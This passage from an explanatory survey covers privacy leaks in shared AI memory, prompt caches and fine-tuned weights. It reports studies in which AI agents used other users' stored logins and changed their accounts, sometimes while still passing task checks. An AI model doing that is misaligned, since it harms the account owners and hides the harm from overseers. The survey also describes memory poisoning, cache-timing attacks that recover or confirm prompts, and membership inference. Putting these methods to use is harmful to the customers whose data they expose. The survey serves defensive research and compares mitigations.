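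The last column shows the effect of a defense that cleans each conversation before saving it. A language model rewrites the record, keeping facts and useful steps and removing personal preferences and local definitions. If the model can't separate the two, the software saves nothing. In Slack, this reduced contamination from 57 to 6 percent, because the memory consisted only of messages and nothing remained once the model had removed the convention.

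The hospital assistant also stored code, which the defense left mostly unchanged. The rewritten question might no longer mention rounding, but the saved program still contained the command to round, and the assistant copied it. This happened more often with MIMIC-III, whose complicated structure made writing new code harder than reusing old code. Conventions about procedure persisted most, falling only from 44 to 41 percent with MIMIC-III and from 64 to 50 percent with eICU. Such a convention can shape a whole program, so there may be no single line to delete.

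Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant write new code from a cleaned description, or check that a stored item is still valid before using it for someone else. They also propose recording the user, task and scope with each item. A label such as "the finance team's definition, for the May report" would at least give the assistant a reason to ask before applying the definition elsewhere.

An attacker can cause the same kind of damage on purpose. Yang and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack in which someone uses ordinary queries to plant records in a shared memory, and the assistant later acts on them for another user. Removing personal preferences from the memory might not stop this, since the attacker can present the planted record as a fact.

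### Using another person's account

Disclosure and contamination can combine when a shared memory contains passwords. Suppose the assistant saved Alice's airline login while booking her flight. When Bob asks it to change his own flight, it might find her login and change hers instead. In *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), So, Liu and colleagues studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They separated three events, which they linked with an equation:

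Pr[account changed] = Pr[login in context] × Pr[agent uses it | in context] × Pr[account changed | used]

When all 763 past logins were in one store, the top five search results included another user's login for 84.7 percent of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 variations of the store and search, that figure ranged from 28.9 to 99.6 percent. Only separate partitions for each user kept other users' logins out of the results entirely.

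The agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek's model used another person's account in none of 60 tasks when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks with the second wording.

To find out when agents would misuse a login, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with somebody else's. The memory listed it under the heading "Credentials recorded in my previous sessions", without naming the owner. Each of the seven models then used the other person's account in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs. Sonnet harmed the victims most, using the wrong account in 31 runs and changing something in it in 15. In the equation, that is 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or 43 percent. When the memory also included the user's own login, misuse fell to one run for DeepSeek's model and none for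 Sonnet.

Naming the owner was nearly as effective. The researchers compared notes that began "Earlier session:" with otherwise identical notes that began "Earlier session for" and the owner's name. Misuse fell from 92 of the 305 paired runs to one. The effect was just as strong when the usernames were phone numbers, so the models were not simply matching names to usernames.

The position of the name seemed to matter. Putting the owner's name in a tag at the end of the line reduced misuse from 28 runs to zero for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet. A general instruction to use only the requester's own logins was also weak, leaving Sonnet with 25 cases of misuse. Named notes also had a small drawback, as agents completed three to five fewer tasks per model with them when the memory contained only correct logins.

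When the notes wrongly named the requester as the owner of someone else's login, DeepSeek's model used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the false name was in a field at the start of the line, the counts were 32 and 30, about as bad as with no name at all. The researchers therefore recommend that the software identify the owner from an authenticated login, not from anything written in the conversation.

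Testing only whether the agent completes its task can miss this harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one of these runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card, even though a tag named the card's owner.

The study shows that labels can prevent misuse, but it doesn't show that they keep a password secret. Alice's login is still in the context when Bob is the user, so the assistant could reveal it if he asked what it remembered. The researchers' audit could not detect that kind of disclosure. They therefore treat owner names as an addition to separate partitions.

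### What deletion must reach

Removing the original note of a secret from a shared memory may leave many copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues list the places these can be: conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the assistant drew from the conversation, shared stores and audit records. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) adds caches and proposes measuring what remains in each layer separately.

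Commercial assistants have this problem even with a single user. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial AI agents, using 732 conversations for each. Complete deletion greatly reduced what the agents revealed, but all five still leaked something afterwards.

Records that never stated a deleted fact can sometimes allow someone to reconstruct it. A second paper called *MemLeak* (2026), unrelated to Mudgal and colleagues' study of leaks between users, tested this with assistants that remember both text and images. After deletion, the remaining texts leaked 18.3 percent of the facts and the remaining images leaked 12.0 percent. Nearly half of the facts leaked by images could not be recovered from text, so a search of the written notes would have missed them. Deleting images by their meaning, and not just by their tags, reduced the share leaked by images to 2.0 percent.

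A system that records every source of a memory can delete more thoroughly, but it may also lose useful memories. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, which treats everything the model could see when it wrote a memory as a source, so it doesn't have to guess what influenced the memory. If a user deletes any source, LinEra makes every memory derived from it unreadable, even to someone who later obtains the store and its current keys.

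In a test with ten long conversations, the researchers deleted 1 percent of the messages. When the model had written its memories from four messages at a time, LinEra erased 3.8 percent of them, close to the 3.9 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁴) that at least one of four messages was deleted. When the model had summarized whole sessions, the same deletions erased 73.0 percent of the memories. A score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with the four-message memories.

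In a shared memory, the lost notes may belong to other people. If the engineer deletes one message, a summary that the whole bid team uses could disappear. The software can write a new summary from the remaining sources, but the team has none until it does. This would happen less often if the software wrote memories from short passages with a single owner.

Deleted data also has to stay deleted after a backup is restored. Suppose the engineer deletes the bid on Tuesday and a fault on Wednesday forces the company to restore Monday's copy. Lin and colleagues require the software to apply later deletions and permission changes to the old copy before anyone uses it. Otherwise the bid returns, and anyone who left the team on Tuesday regains access.

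To check a deletion, they propose setting a limit ε on the chance that a test query reveals the deleted item:

Pr[query reveals the item after deletion] ≤ ε

Before deleting an item, testers need to confirm that their queries can find it, since poor queries would find nothing afterwards whether or not the deletion worked. An assistant in the middle of a task may still have the deleted memory in a working summary, a plan or saved model state, so testers have to check those as well as the memory store.

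## Prompt caches and what response times reveal

Providers keep prompt-cache entries for about five minutes to 24 hours, according to Sun and Xiao, so a secret usually stays in the cache for much less time than it would in a persistent memory. Nobody can get the assistant to repeat a cache entry, either. But if companies A and B share a cache, B may be able to tell from response times whether A has recently sent a particular text.

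### How a cache hit saves time

A model answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it computes the key and value tensors for every token in the prompt. It then uses those tensors to write the answer one token at a time. The user sees nothing until prefill ends, so engineers measure the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer.

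The tensors for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so a server can reuse them only if the new prompt is identical from its first word up to that token. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of two users who ask for the same installation instructions, one for Windows and the other for Linux. The server can reuse everything before the last word if only that word differs, but it can reuse nothing if the first word differs.

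vLLM, an open-source program for running models, splits each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. It gives each block a key by applying a hash function *H*, which turns any input into a short code:

h₀ = H(tokens₀)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokensⱼ)

Here tokensⱼ is the text of block *j*. Each key includes the previous one, so the key for the sixth block matches only if all six blocks do. The server looks up the keys in order, reuses the saved tensors until a key is missing, and computes the rest. SGLang, another open-source program, stores prompts in a tree instead and can match them token by token.

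The time saved by caching is easy to measure. *Governing the KV Cache* reports a test in which a model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce its first token when 2,119 tokens of the prompt were new, and 32.8 milliseconds when they were cached. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four small models with llama.cpp and found larger gaps. Depending on the model, the first token took 20 to 318 milliseconds when the prompt was cached and 786 to 2,998 milliseconds when it was not. The cached and uncached times did not overlap, even when the requests crossed the internet from a home connection.

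### Attacks that rebuild a prompt

Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attacker could use a shared cache to recover another user's prompt one token at a time. Their attack, PromptPeek, relied on the order of the replies. The serving software SGLang could be set to prioritize the waiting request that had the longest match in the cache. The attacker sent several guesses for the victim's next token among many dummy requests, and the reply to the correct guess came back early. The attacker then added that token to the known text and repeated the process.

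On the researchers' own server, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the user's input 99 percent of the time when the attacker knew the surrounding template, and succeeded 95 percent of the time with no background knowledge. In one case, 60 requests revealed a person's gender, age, weight and height. The attack worked only while the victim's entry stayed in memory, and heavy use pushed entries out. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By the time of publication, ByteDance had acknowledged it, and the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang. Sun and Xiao found that by October 2026 SGLang served requests in order of arrival by default, which removes this particular signal.

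An attack called "The Early Bird Catches the Leak" timed each guess directly. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, list its average success rate as 89 percent, with about 113 requests needed per token. According to *Governing the KV Cache*, the attack depended on a cache that could match a single token. Recent versions of vLLM no longer offer that setting, so an attacker would have to guess a whole block of 16 tokens before seeing any effect.

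InputSnatch, a third attack, avoided that difficulty by targeting prompts built from templates. The attacker knows the template and tries different values for the part that varies. *Governing the KV Cache* reports that the attack recovered the disease in 62 percent of medical prompts, but only 13.5 percent of the symptom descriptions, which are longer and less predictable.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), by Gu and colleagues, reports a statistical test of whether commercial services cache prompts and how widely they share the cached prompts. The test uses 250 samples to compare response times for prompts that could be in the cache with those for prompts that could not. The evidence was weaker when the prompts or their matching openings were shorter, but the test detected caching in models of every size. When one user repeatedly sent the same text to an OpenAI embedding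 model, most replies took about 0.08 to 0.12 seconds, but some took less than 0.04. The faster replies show that there was a cache, but not whether a different user could have benefited from it.

Providers now keep different customers' caches separate partly because of such attacks. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, gives this reason in its documentation. vLLM's documentation gives the same reason for an option that lets operators separate different users' cache keys.

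### Confirming a suspected text

Confirming a text is far easier than reconstructing one. *Governing the KV Cache* compares the two for a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and a cache with blocks of 16. If the attacker knows nothing about a block, there are 152,000¹⁶, or about 10⁸³, possibilities. If the block is a form that asks for the transactions on a bank account, and only the eight-digit account number is unknown, there are 10⁸ possibilities. Checking one account number takes a single request, regardless of the block size. An attacker with a list of customers could find out which of them a bank's assistant had recently dealt with.

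The success rates of published attacks are hard to compare because some attacks recover an unknown sentence, while others pick the right one from a list. Sources can also describe the same attack differently. *Governing the KV Cache* classifies PromptPeek as choosing among known prompts, whereas Wu and colleagues describe it as rebuilding prompts token by token.

In the harbour example, B could test each of the 100 candidate sentences with a separate probe. But B must also reproduce everything before the price in A's prompt, including the assistant's instructions and any earlier messages, because one different word near the beginning would change every later key. B must also know enough of the text after the price to complete the block that contains it.

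Repeating a test doesn't help much either. B's first probe stores a copy of the sentence in the cache, so a second probe would find a copy whether or not A had sent the sentence. B can't run another clean test of that sentence until the copy expires.

### Caches that return the content itself

Timing attacks reveal that a text is present without showing it. Two other kinds of saved data can give one user the content directly.

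An answer cache stores finished answers so the application doesn't have to run the model again. Some answer caches require the whole prompt to be identical. Others, called semantic caches, compare embeddings, as a document search does, and return a stored answer if the new question is similar enough. Suppose A asks what its harbour bid is, and the software stores the answer. If B shares the cache and asks the same question about its own bid, B could receive A's figure of $41.7 million without measuring anything or intending an attack.

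Semantic caches can also leak through timing, because a stored answer arrives sooner than a new one. InputSnatch probed a semantic cache with groups of related questions and recovered between 43 and 100 percent of the content, depending on the legal subject. Adding a secret value to the cache key protects a prompt cache but not a semantic cache, which finds answers by similarity, so the software has to keep each customer's answers in a separate index.

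The other case involves an option in llama.cpp that lets clients save the state of a conversation and restore it later. The flaw that Ibrahim and colleagues found affects servers that use this option. The server checked that a client had a valid password-like key, but not that the saved state belonged to that client.

After each of the 200 successful restorations, the researchers asked the model to continue the conversation, and in 126 cases it repeated the victim's secret. Two of the four models each repeated it in all 50 trials, a third in 25, and the fourth in only one. The fourth model's low rate offers little protection, because the attacker already has the restored conversation and can keep asking. An ownership check would fix the flaw but would not affect the timing of the prompt cache, which the same server also shared between clients.

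### Where the saved time goes

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay every cache hit until it took as long as a miss. The user would gain nothing from the cache, but the provider would still save computing time. Sun and Xiao showed in November 2026 that the delay does not hide hits, because a cache hit also speeds up the requests waiting behind it.

Serving software works in steps, taking waiting requests in order of arrival until it reaches a limit, often 2,048 tokens, and starting the next step as soon as the last one ends. If a cache hit removes 1,024 tokens of work, everything behind it in the queue moves forward by 1,024 tokens. When Sun and Xiao put 16 requests behind such a hit on an otherwise idle server, each request got the full saving and finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

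An attacker can make the effect larger by choosing the requests' lengths. Suppose the step limit is 2,048 tokens and B wants to test a text of 1,024 tokens. B sends a probe containing that text and 48 tokens of new text. B immediately follows it with a "listener", an unrelated request of 2,000 tokens that asks for a one-token answer.

- If the text is cached, the server has to process 48 + 2,000 = 2,048 tokens. They fit into one step, and the listener gets its answer at the end of it.
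- If the text isn't cached, the server has to process 1,024 + 48 + 2,000 = 3,072 tokens. The last 1,024 tokens of the listener have to wait for the next step, so its answer arrives one step later.

B first sends a long request to keep the server busy while the other requests join the queue, and adds a second listener at the end. With these four requests, the listener's answer came about 153 milliseconds after the first reply when the text was cached and about 304 to 309 milliseconds after when it was not. The advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty, was 0.985 to 0.989.

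The method worked even when the cached text was only 16 tokens long, so short that it hardly changes the probe's own response time. In a similar test with eight listeners, an attacker who timed the listeners had an advantage of 0.987, compared with 0.07 for one who timed only the probe.

### Reading the queue on a busy server

Other customers' requests take up part of each step, so the attacker can't rely on absolute times on a busy server. Sun and Xiao instead send a series of short listener requests before the probe and another series after it. Listeners that finish in the same step return at almost the same moment. The attacker can use these groups to tell where each step ended and whether the probe used as much of the queue as an uncached text would have.

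The attacker has to send the whole row in a short burst, so that nobody else's request gets in between. If other requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that none arrives during a period *w* is

Pr[no interruption] = e^(−λw)

At half load, the test server received 2.27 other requests per second. To test a text of 1,024 tokens, the attacker sent 51 requests in about 76 milliseconds, and an interruption could affect the result during a period of about 98 milliseconds. The chance that no other request arrived in that period was therefore e^(−2.27 × 0.098), or 80 percent. The attack did better than this suggests, because most interruptions did not change the result.

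Sun and Xiao measured the advantage of at least 0.98 with a single probe by testing this method while replaying recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud service to represent the other customers. An early version had done worse with the shortest texts, of 256 tokens, so they corrected the design and then repeated the experiment without further changes.

Even with such an advantage, a positive result may be wrong when most candidates are false. Sun and Xiao put the false-alarm rate below 0.61 percent. If exactly one of B's 100 candidate sentences is in the cache, a positive result would be right at least 62 percent of the time. With 1,000 candidates, that minimum falls to 14 percent.

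They also attacked an assistant that searched 48 Wikipedia articles. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and tried to work out which of four passages the search had ranked first. The attacker identified the right passage 97 percent of the time on an idle server and 85 percent at half load, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The passages were public, but knowing which one ranked first revealed what the victim had asked about.

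### What weakens the attack

Even this attack only confirms a text the attacker already has in full. It doesn't rebuild a prompt token by token, and it works less well if a provider spreads requests over several servers. The table shows the advantage at a quarter and half of the servers' capacity.

| Servers | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One | at least 0.98 | at least 0.98 |
| Two, with similar prompts sent to the same server | 0.87–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 |
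| Four, with similar prompts sent to the same server | 0.60–0.71 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Four used in rotation, one probe | 0.02–0.11 | not tested |
| Four used in rotation, one probe for each | 0.34–0.41 | 0.62–0.74 |

Rotating requests among servers protects A mainly because B's probe usually reaches a server that has never processed A's text. But A's own later requests usually miss the cache for the same reason, so the provider loses much of the benefit of caching.

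At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage on one server fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, largely because the server had already removed A's text to make room for other data. More powerful hardware can also reduce the advantage, because it processes more tokens in each step, so short texts make less difference. On one newer type of graphics processor, the advantage for a text of 1,024 tokens was at most 0.45. Sun and Xiao did not attack a commercial service, where the number of servers and the step limit are usually unknown.

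In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) found that load had a much sharper effect on a live vLLM server. Abu Bakar measured the gap between cached and uncached response times relative to their usual variation. Just two simulated users reduced this measure from 0.78 to 0.21, and adding more users made no clear difference. The AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, fell from 0.65 to between 0.53 and 0.57.

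The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Abu Bakar timed the probe itself, as the earlier attacks did. Sun and Xiao also found that this timing revealed little about a 1,024-token text once other customers were using the server, with an advantage of at most 0.19, but their listeners could still detect the text under the same load. A busy server therefore gives some protection against the older attacks but much less against the new one.

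### Why a useful shared cache must leak

Sun and Xiao also prove that the problem isn't specific to their attack. If B gets faster replies because of something A wrote, that speed is evidence of what A wrote. Their theorem limits how much B can gain for a given amount of leakage.

Suppose *k* other accounts have sent the same text, and the provider allows an attacker an advantage of at most ε in detecting whether any one of them sent it. Now imagine replacing the text in one account's requests with random text of the same length. By assumption, this changes the probability of anything B observes by at most ε. Replacing it in the second account's requests changes the probability by at most another ε. After *k* replacements nobody else has sent the text, so B can't benefit from anyone else's copy, and the total change is at most *k*ε. If B's benefit is measured on a scale with range *R*, then

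B's average gain ≤ R × k × ε

Suppose B's waiting time can range from 0 to 2 seconds and the provider allows an advantage of 0.01. If only A has sent the text, B can save at most 2 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.02 seconds on average. A cache hit on a 4,096-token text normally saves about 0.3 seconds, so B would lose nearly all the benefit. If ten other accounts have sent the text, the limit rises to 0.2 seconds. With 100 accounts, it reaches 2 seconds, which is the whole range, so the theorem no longer limits the saving.

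This makes sense because a text that 100 customers have sent reveals little about any one of them. The theorem permits sharing a popular template but permits almost no sharing of a private memo. It applies to customers who stay within the provider's rate limits, and it assumes that A's later requests don't reveal the secret in some other way.

With ε = 0, customers gain nothing from each other's text, although the provider can still save some computing. Sun and Xiao describe a server that skips the cached work but holds each reply until it would have been ready without the hit. Because the server can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it has to wait slightly longer than that. This extra waiting adds up whether or not hits occur. In one illustration, it used up the saving from a 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

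### Separate keys or selective sharing

The simplest defense is to give each account a secret value, called a salt, and include it in the first key:

h₀ = H(salt, tokens₀)

Every later key depends on the first, so A's and B's keys then differ for every block, even if their prompts are identical. B's probe therefore never matches A's text. This method leaks nothing under Sun and Xiao's definition, and they recommend it for any provider that needs to isolate customers from one another.

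With separate caches, the system has to compute and store common text again for each account. Chu and colleagues found that separate caches for each user increased the time to first token by 2 to 9 percent for one model and 8 to 39 percent for a larger one. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) report an increase of about 45 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model. Both teams were proposing alternatives to separate caches. The added time and storage depend on how much text users have in common. In the three collections that Chu and colleagues examined, between 9 and 63 percent of the cached material was reusable across users.

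*Governing the KV Cache* suggests a compromise for prompts that begin with the same instructions. The software would add the salt only at the first private block, so customers could share the instructions but nothing after them. The paper estimates that this would retain 93 percent of the benefit for a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones. The compromise would still reveal that somebody had recently used those instructions, which matters if they are one company's confidential instructions.

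Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to detect private text automatically. It treats every new block as private until the text has passed a series of filters, and only then shares it. The filters are simple rules for items such as phone numbers, a small language model for less obvious information, and the main model for uncertain cases. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV reduced the time to first token by up to 41 percent and processed up to 2.66 times as many requests.

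Chu and colleagues report that SafeKV stopped the attacker from distinguishing hits from misses in more than 94 percent of cases on average. Separate keys give a stronger assurance, because a private block that passes SafeKV's filters is as exposed as it would be in an ordinary shared cache. SafeKV also monitors for suspicious patterns of use and can make a shared block private again. But the paper is inconsistent about what triggers this safeguard, giving an unusually high number of users per hit in one passage and an unusually low number in another.

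Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom had already worked on PromptPeek, present a more selective method, CachePrune, in *CACHEPRUNE*. It removes only the sensitive words and shares the tensors for the surrounding text, even when that text appears at a different place in another prompt. In one collection of prompts with retrieved documents, users had written only 8.8 percent of the text, and a privacy detector marked 0.2 percent of all the text as sensitive. Sharing the rest made the first token arrive up to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing.

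An attacker could still guess the missing words from the ones around them. When Wu and colleagues tested this, the attacker recovered 2.2 percent of the missing words exactly and produced another wording with the same meaning in 6.4 percent of cases. These figures apply only if the detector finds everything sensitive. Detectors of this kind look mainly for personal information such as names and account numbers, so they might well miss "$41.7 million", which identifies nobody. A company would have to add its own rules for prices and project names.

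Sun and Xiao raise another objection to selective sharing. Even if every shared document is harmless, revealing that A's assistant retrieved it may still do harm, as their test with Wikipedia passages showed. They also found that a defense's own records can leak information. CacheSolidarity, another system, marks a block after a second account uses it and then restricts its use, but an attacker could detect the marks with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

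### Random delays and Mirage

A provider can leave the cache shared and add a random delay to every reply. This needs no privacy filter, but the delays have to be long because an attacker can average response times. Averaging across 16 listeners reduces the effect of independent random delays by a factor of four, the square root of 16, without changing the difference between a cache hit and a miss.

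*Governing the KV Cache* reports that random variation of 20 milliseconds stopped a simulated attack that timed single replies. With the same variation, Sun and Xiao's listeners still had an advantage above 0.98 on a server with other customers. Reducing that advantage to 0.1 on an idle server required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the text and the attacker's method. These delays are far longer than the time the cache saves, especially for short texts.

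Mirage, by Yan and Zhang, delays replies only when someone appears to be guessing a secret. Reconstructing a secret requires trying many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users rarely do. Mirage counts the new continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. The first gets a normal reply. From the second on, Mirage makes replies about as slow as the slowest 3 percent of ordinary cache misses. It delays the whole reply by the same amount, so the pace of the later words reveals nothing.

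The server still uses the cache at full speed. Yan and Zhang report that Mirage reduced the success rate of three published attacks to nearly that of guessing and processed up to 1.6 times as many requests as systems with separate caches. They defend the free first guess by arguing that one test is of little use against an unpredictable secret. If B has 100 equally likely prices to choose from, one test has a 1 percent chance of finding the right price.

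This argument is much weaker for secrets with only a few possible values. If B wants to confirm that A is using a particular tender document, one free guess may be enough. Mirage also keeps a separate count for each logged-in user, so someone with ten accounts would get ten free guesses.

Sun and Xiao's attack is probably a bigger problem for Mirage. They did not test Mirage itself, but they tested a perfect version of the same disguise, in which a hit looked exactly like a miss. Their listener requests still detected the text with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99. Mirage leaves the server's schedule unchanged, so these requests would still finish early after a hit. It also delays only replies to the opening under suspicion, so it would not delay the listener requests, which contain unrelated text.

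A provider could instead try to block the bursts of listeners. Sun and Xiao point out that some honest customers also send batches of long documents and ask for one-word answers, for example to sort the documents into categories. If an attacker copied that pattern, the provider couldn't block the attack without blocking those customers too.

### Intermediaries that merge accounts

Separate keys protect only the accounts that the provider can tell apart. If A and B buy access through the same reseller or gateway (a service that offers models from several providers through one interface), and that intermediary sends all requests through its own account, the provider gives A and B the same salt. They then share a cache again, even though the provider's documentation correctly says that each account has its own cache.

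Sun and Xiao report that they and others have seen intermediaries merge their customers in this way in live services. According to a summary by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, *KeyPooling* tested five gateway configurations that deliberately pooled customers. In all five, one customer's request could reuse another's cached text. This confirms the mechanism but does not show how many commercial gateways are configured that way.

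B may not even need to time responses in this situation. Providers often charge less for cached text, so a usage record or bill that shows the discount reveals a cache hit. If the intermediary passes those details on to its customers, a busy server or a random delay would not hide the hit.

The provider can't solve this alone, because it doesn't know who the intermediary's customers are. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept a separate isolation key with each request, as vLLM already does, and that the intermediary supply a different one for each customer. If a provider doesn't offer this, the intermediary could start every prompt with a secret random string unique to the customer. That would change the first cache key and therefore all the later ones, but it would also add a few tokens to each prompt and prevent any cache reuse between customers.

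Company A has the same problem on a smaller scale if all its staff use one account. The provider's salt stops B from testing what A's staff have asked, but the engineer could still test whether the HR director has recently asked about a particular pay cut. To prevent this, A's own software would have to send a different isolation key for each department, and perhaps for each person.

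## What fine-tuned weights reveal about their training data

Texts in a prompt cache usually expire within a day. Training a model on company A's documents leaves traces of them in the weights for as long as the model is in use. Nobody can delete a single memo from the weights, as they could from a cache, or attach an access control list to the memo there.

During training, software compares the model's prediction at each position of a text with the token that actually comes next. It then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The standard measure of error is the loss. For a text *x* with *n* predicted tokens, it is

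L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token *i* | the tokens before it)

A low loss on a text means that the model predicts the text well. Training is supposed to lower the loss on all texts of a similar kind, but it tends to lower it most on the exact texts in the training set. Researchers call this memorization. In strong cases, the model can reproduce a training text. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) counts a passage as memorized if the model reproduces it exactly when it is given the preceding *k* tokens and always chooses the most probable next token.

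### Two tests for membership

The simplest membership test, which Yeom and colleagues studied, answers "present" if the loss is below a threshold. Its weakness is that stock phrases have a low loss whether or not they were in the training set. The attacker can correct for this with a reference model that never saw the text:

S(x) = L_reference(x) − L_target(x) = (1/n) × log [p_target(x) / p_reference(x)]

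A likelihood-ratio test measures how much more probable a text is under the target model than under a reference model. If the target is fine-tuned, the obvious reference is its base model, which is often public.

Suppose B can examine a model that A has fine-tuned, and B tests it on two sentences of ten tokens each. Only the first sentence was in A's training set.

| Sentence | Loss, base model | Loss, fine-tuned model | S |
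|---|---|---|---|
| "Our bid for the harbour contract is $41.7 million" | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| "Please let me know if you have any questions" | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the loss test wrongly accepts the polite formula and rejects the bid. The ratio test, with a threshold of 0.5, gets both right. Over ten tokens, a difference of 0.8 per token makes the bid sentence e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable under the fine-tuned model, while the polite formula is only about 2.7 times as probable.

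To choose a threshold, B needs sentences that were certainly not in the training set but resemble A's documents. Training on A's memos makes other construction memos more probable too, so a threshold based on recipes would produce many false alarms. A stronger version called LiRA (likelihood ratio attack) trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model's loss on the text resembles.

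All these tests require the probability of each token in a text that the attacker supplies. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can calculate these probabilities, but a chat window shows only words. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that commercial services such as OpenAI's do not provide the internal values that these attacks use. Most of the following results therefore apply to an attacker who has more access than an ordinary customer.

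### Why pretraining data is hard to recognize

Pretraining is the stage in which a base model learns from an enormous collection of text, before any fine-tuning. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested membership attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same public collection. In most settings, the attacks barely beat guessing.

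One reason they give is that the model is trained on each text only once or a few times, among a huge number of others, so no single text changes the weights much. They also found that the boundary between present and absent texts is fuzzy. For example, an article missing from the training set may quote paragraphs from one in it. Earlier studies had reported better results, but many used texts published after the model's training as their absent examples, and the topics of those texts alone can reveal that they were absent.

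The attacks might have been too weak to detect traces of the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA with 128 reference models for each attack, which required pretraining more than 4,000 models. The largest had about a billion parameters. On models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the stronger attack found a faint trace, with an AUC between 0.547 and 0.699 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test).

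Training repeatedly on the same data made the trace stronger. Hayes and colleagues trained a small model once on a whole dataset and got an AUC of 0.620. When they trained it twice on half the dataset, so that it processed the same amount of text, the AUC was 0.744. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference does work on large models if the attacker combines weak results from many documents. Suppose that being in the training set shifts a document's score by a fifth of its normal variation. One score is then weak evidence, but the average of 100 independent scores varies only a tenth as much, so the same shift is twice the average's normal variation. B could use this to find out whether a provider had trained on A's archive, even if the test could not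 identify any particular memo.

### Small training sets seen several times

Training data is much easier for an attacker to infer after fine-tuning than after pretraining. The fine-tuning set may contain thousands of documents instead of billions, the model usually trains on each one several times, and the base model is a nearly ideal reference for comparison.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, trained a different reference model on text generated by the target itself. Their attacker prompts the target with short pieces of public text and fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on the replies. A memorized text should be noticeably more probable than slightly reworded versions of it. The attacker measures this difference in both models and concludes that the text was in the fine-tuning data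 if the difference is much larger in the target. The attack requires token probabilities from the target and the ability to fine-tune the base model, but not the target's weights.

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, describe a simpler attack called EZ-MIA, which looks only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. Training pushes up the probability *p* of the correct token with a force proportional to 1 − *p*. A token that the model already expects with a probability of 0.95 gets a push of 0.05, while one with a probability of 0.02 gets a push of 0.98. Most of the evidence of training is therefore where the model predicts badly. The score is

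EZ(x) = total increase in log-probability at wrong guesses / total decrease in log-probability at wrong guesses

where the changes are relative to the base model. The attacker needs token probabilities from both models but doesn't have to train anything.

The table shows the percentage of training texts that each attack detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles, and the other two collections are news.

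| Attack and study | Model | Passes | WikiText | AG News | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-prompt calibration, Fu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, adapter | 10 | 64.2 | 39.5 | 42.0 |
| Self-prompt calibration, rerun by Ilić and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, adapter | 3 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| EZ-MIA, Ilić and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, adapter | 3 | 9.4 | 46.7 | 17.6 |
| EZ-MIA, Ilić and colleagues | GPT-2, all weights | 3 | 66.3 | 39.4 | 82.6 |

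Self-prompt calibration did far worse in the rerun, although Ilić and colleagues used the original code. The most likely reason is the number of training passes. Ran and colleagues criticize tests with ten passes because by then the models have overfitted (they fit their training texts much better than new ones), and almost any attack works. Fu and colleagues say they stopped training early to avoid this. This explanation isn't certain, because the models also differed and neither study isolated the effect of the number of passes.

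The last row involves a much older and smaller model, with only 124 million parameters, but its owner changed every weight. The other rows involve low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual way of making an adapter. LoRA leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + AB

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together contain about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many, which leaves less room for memorizing individual texts.

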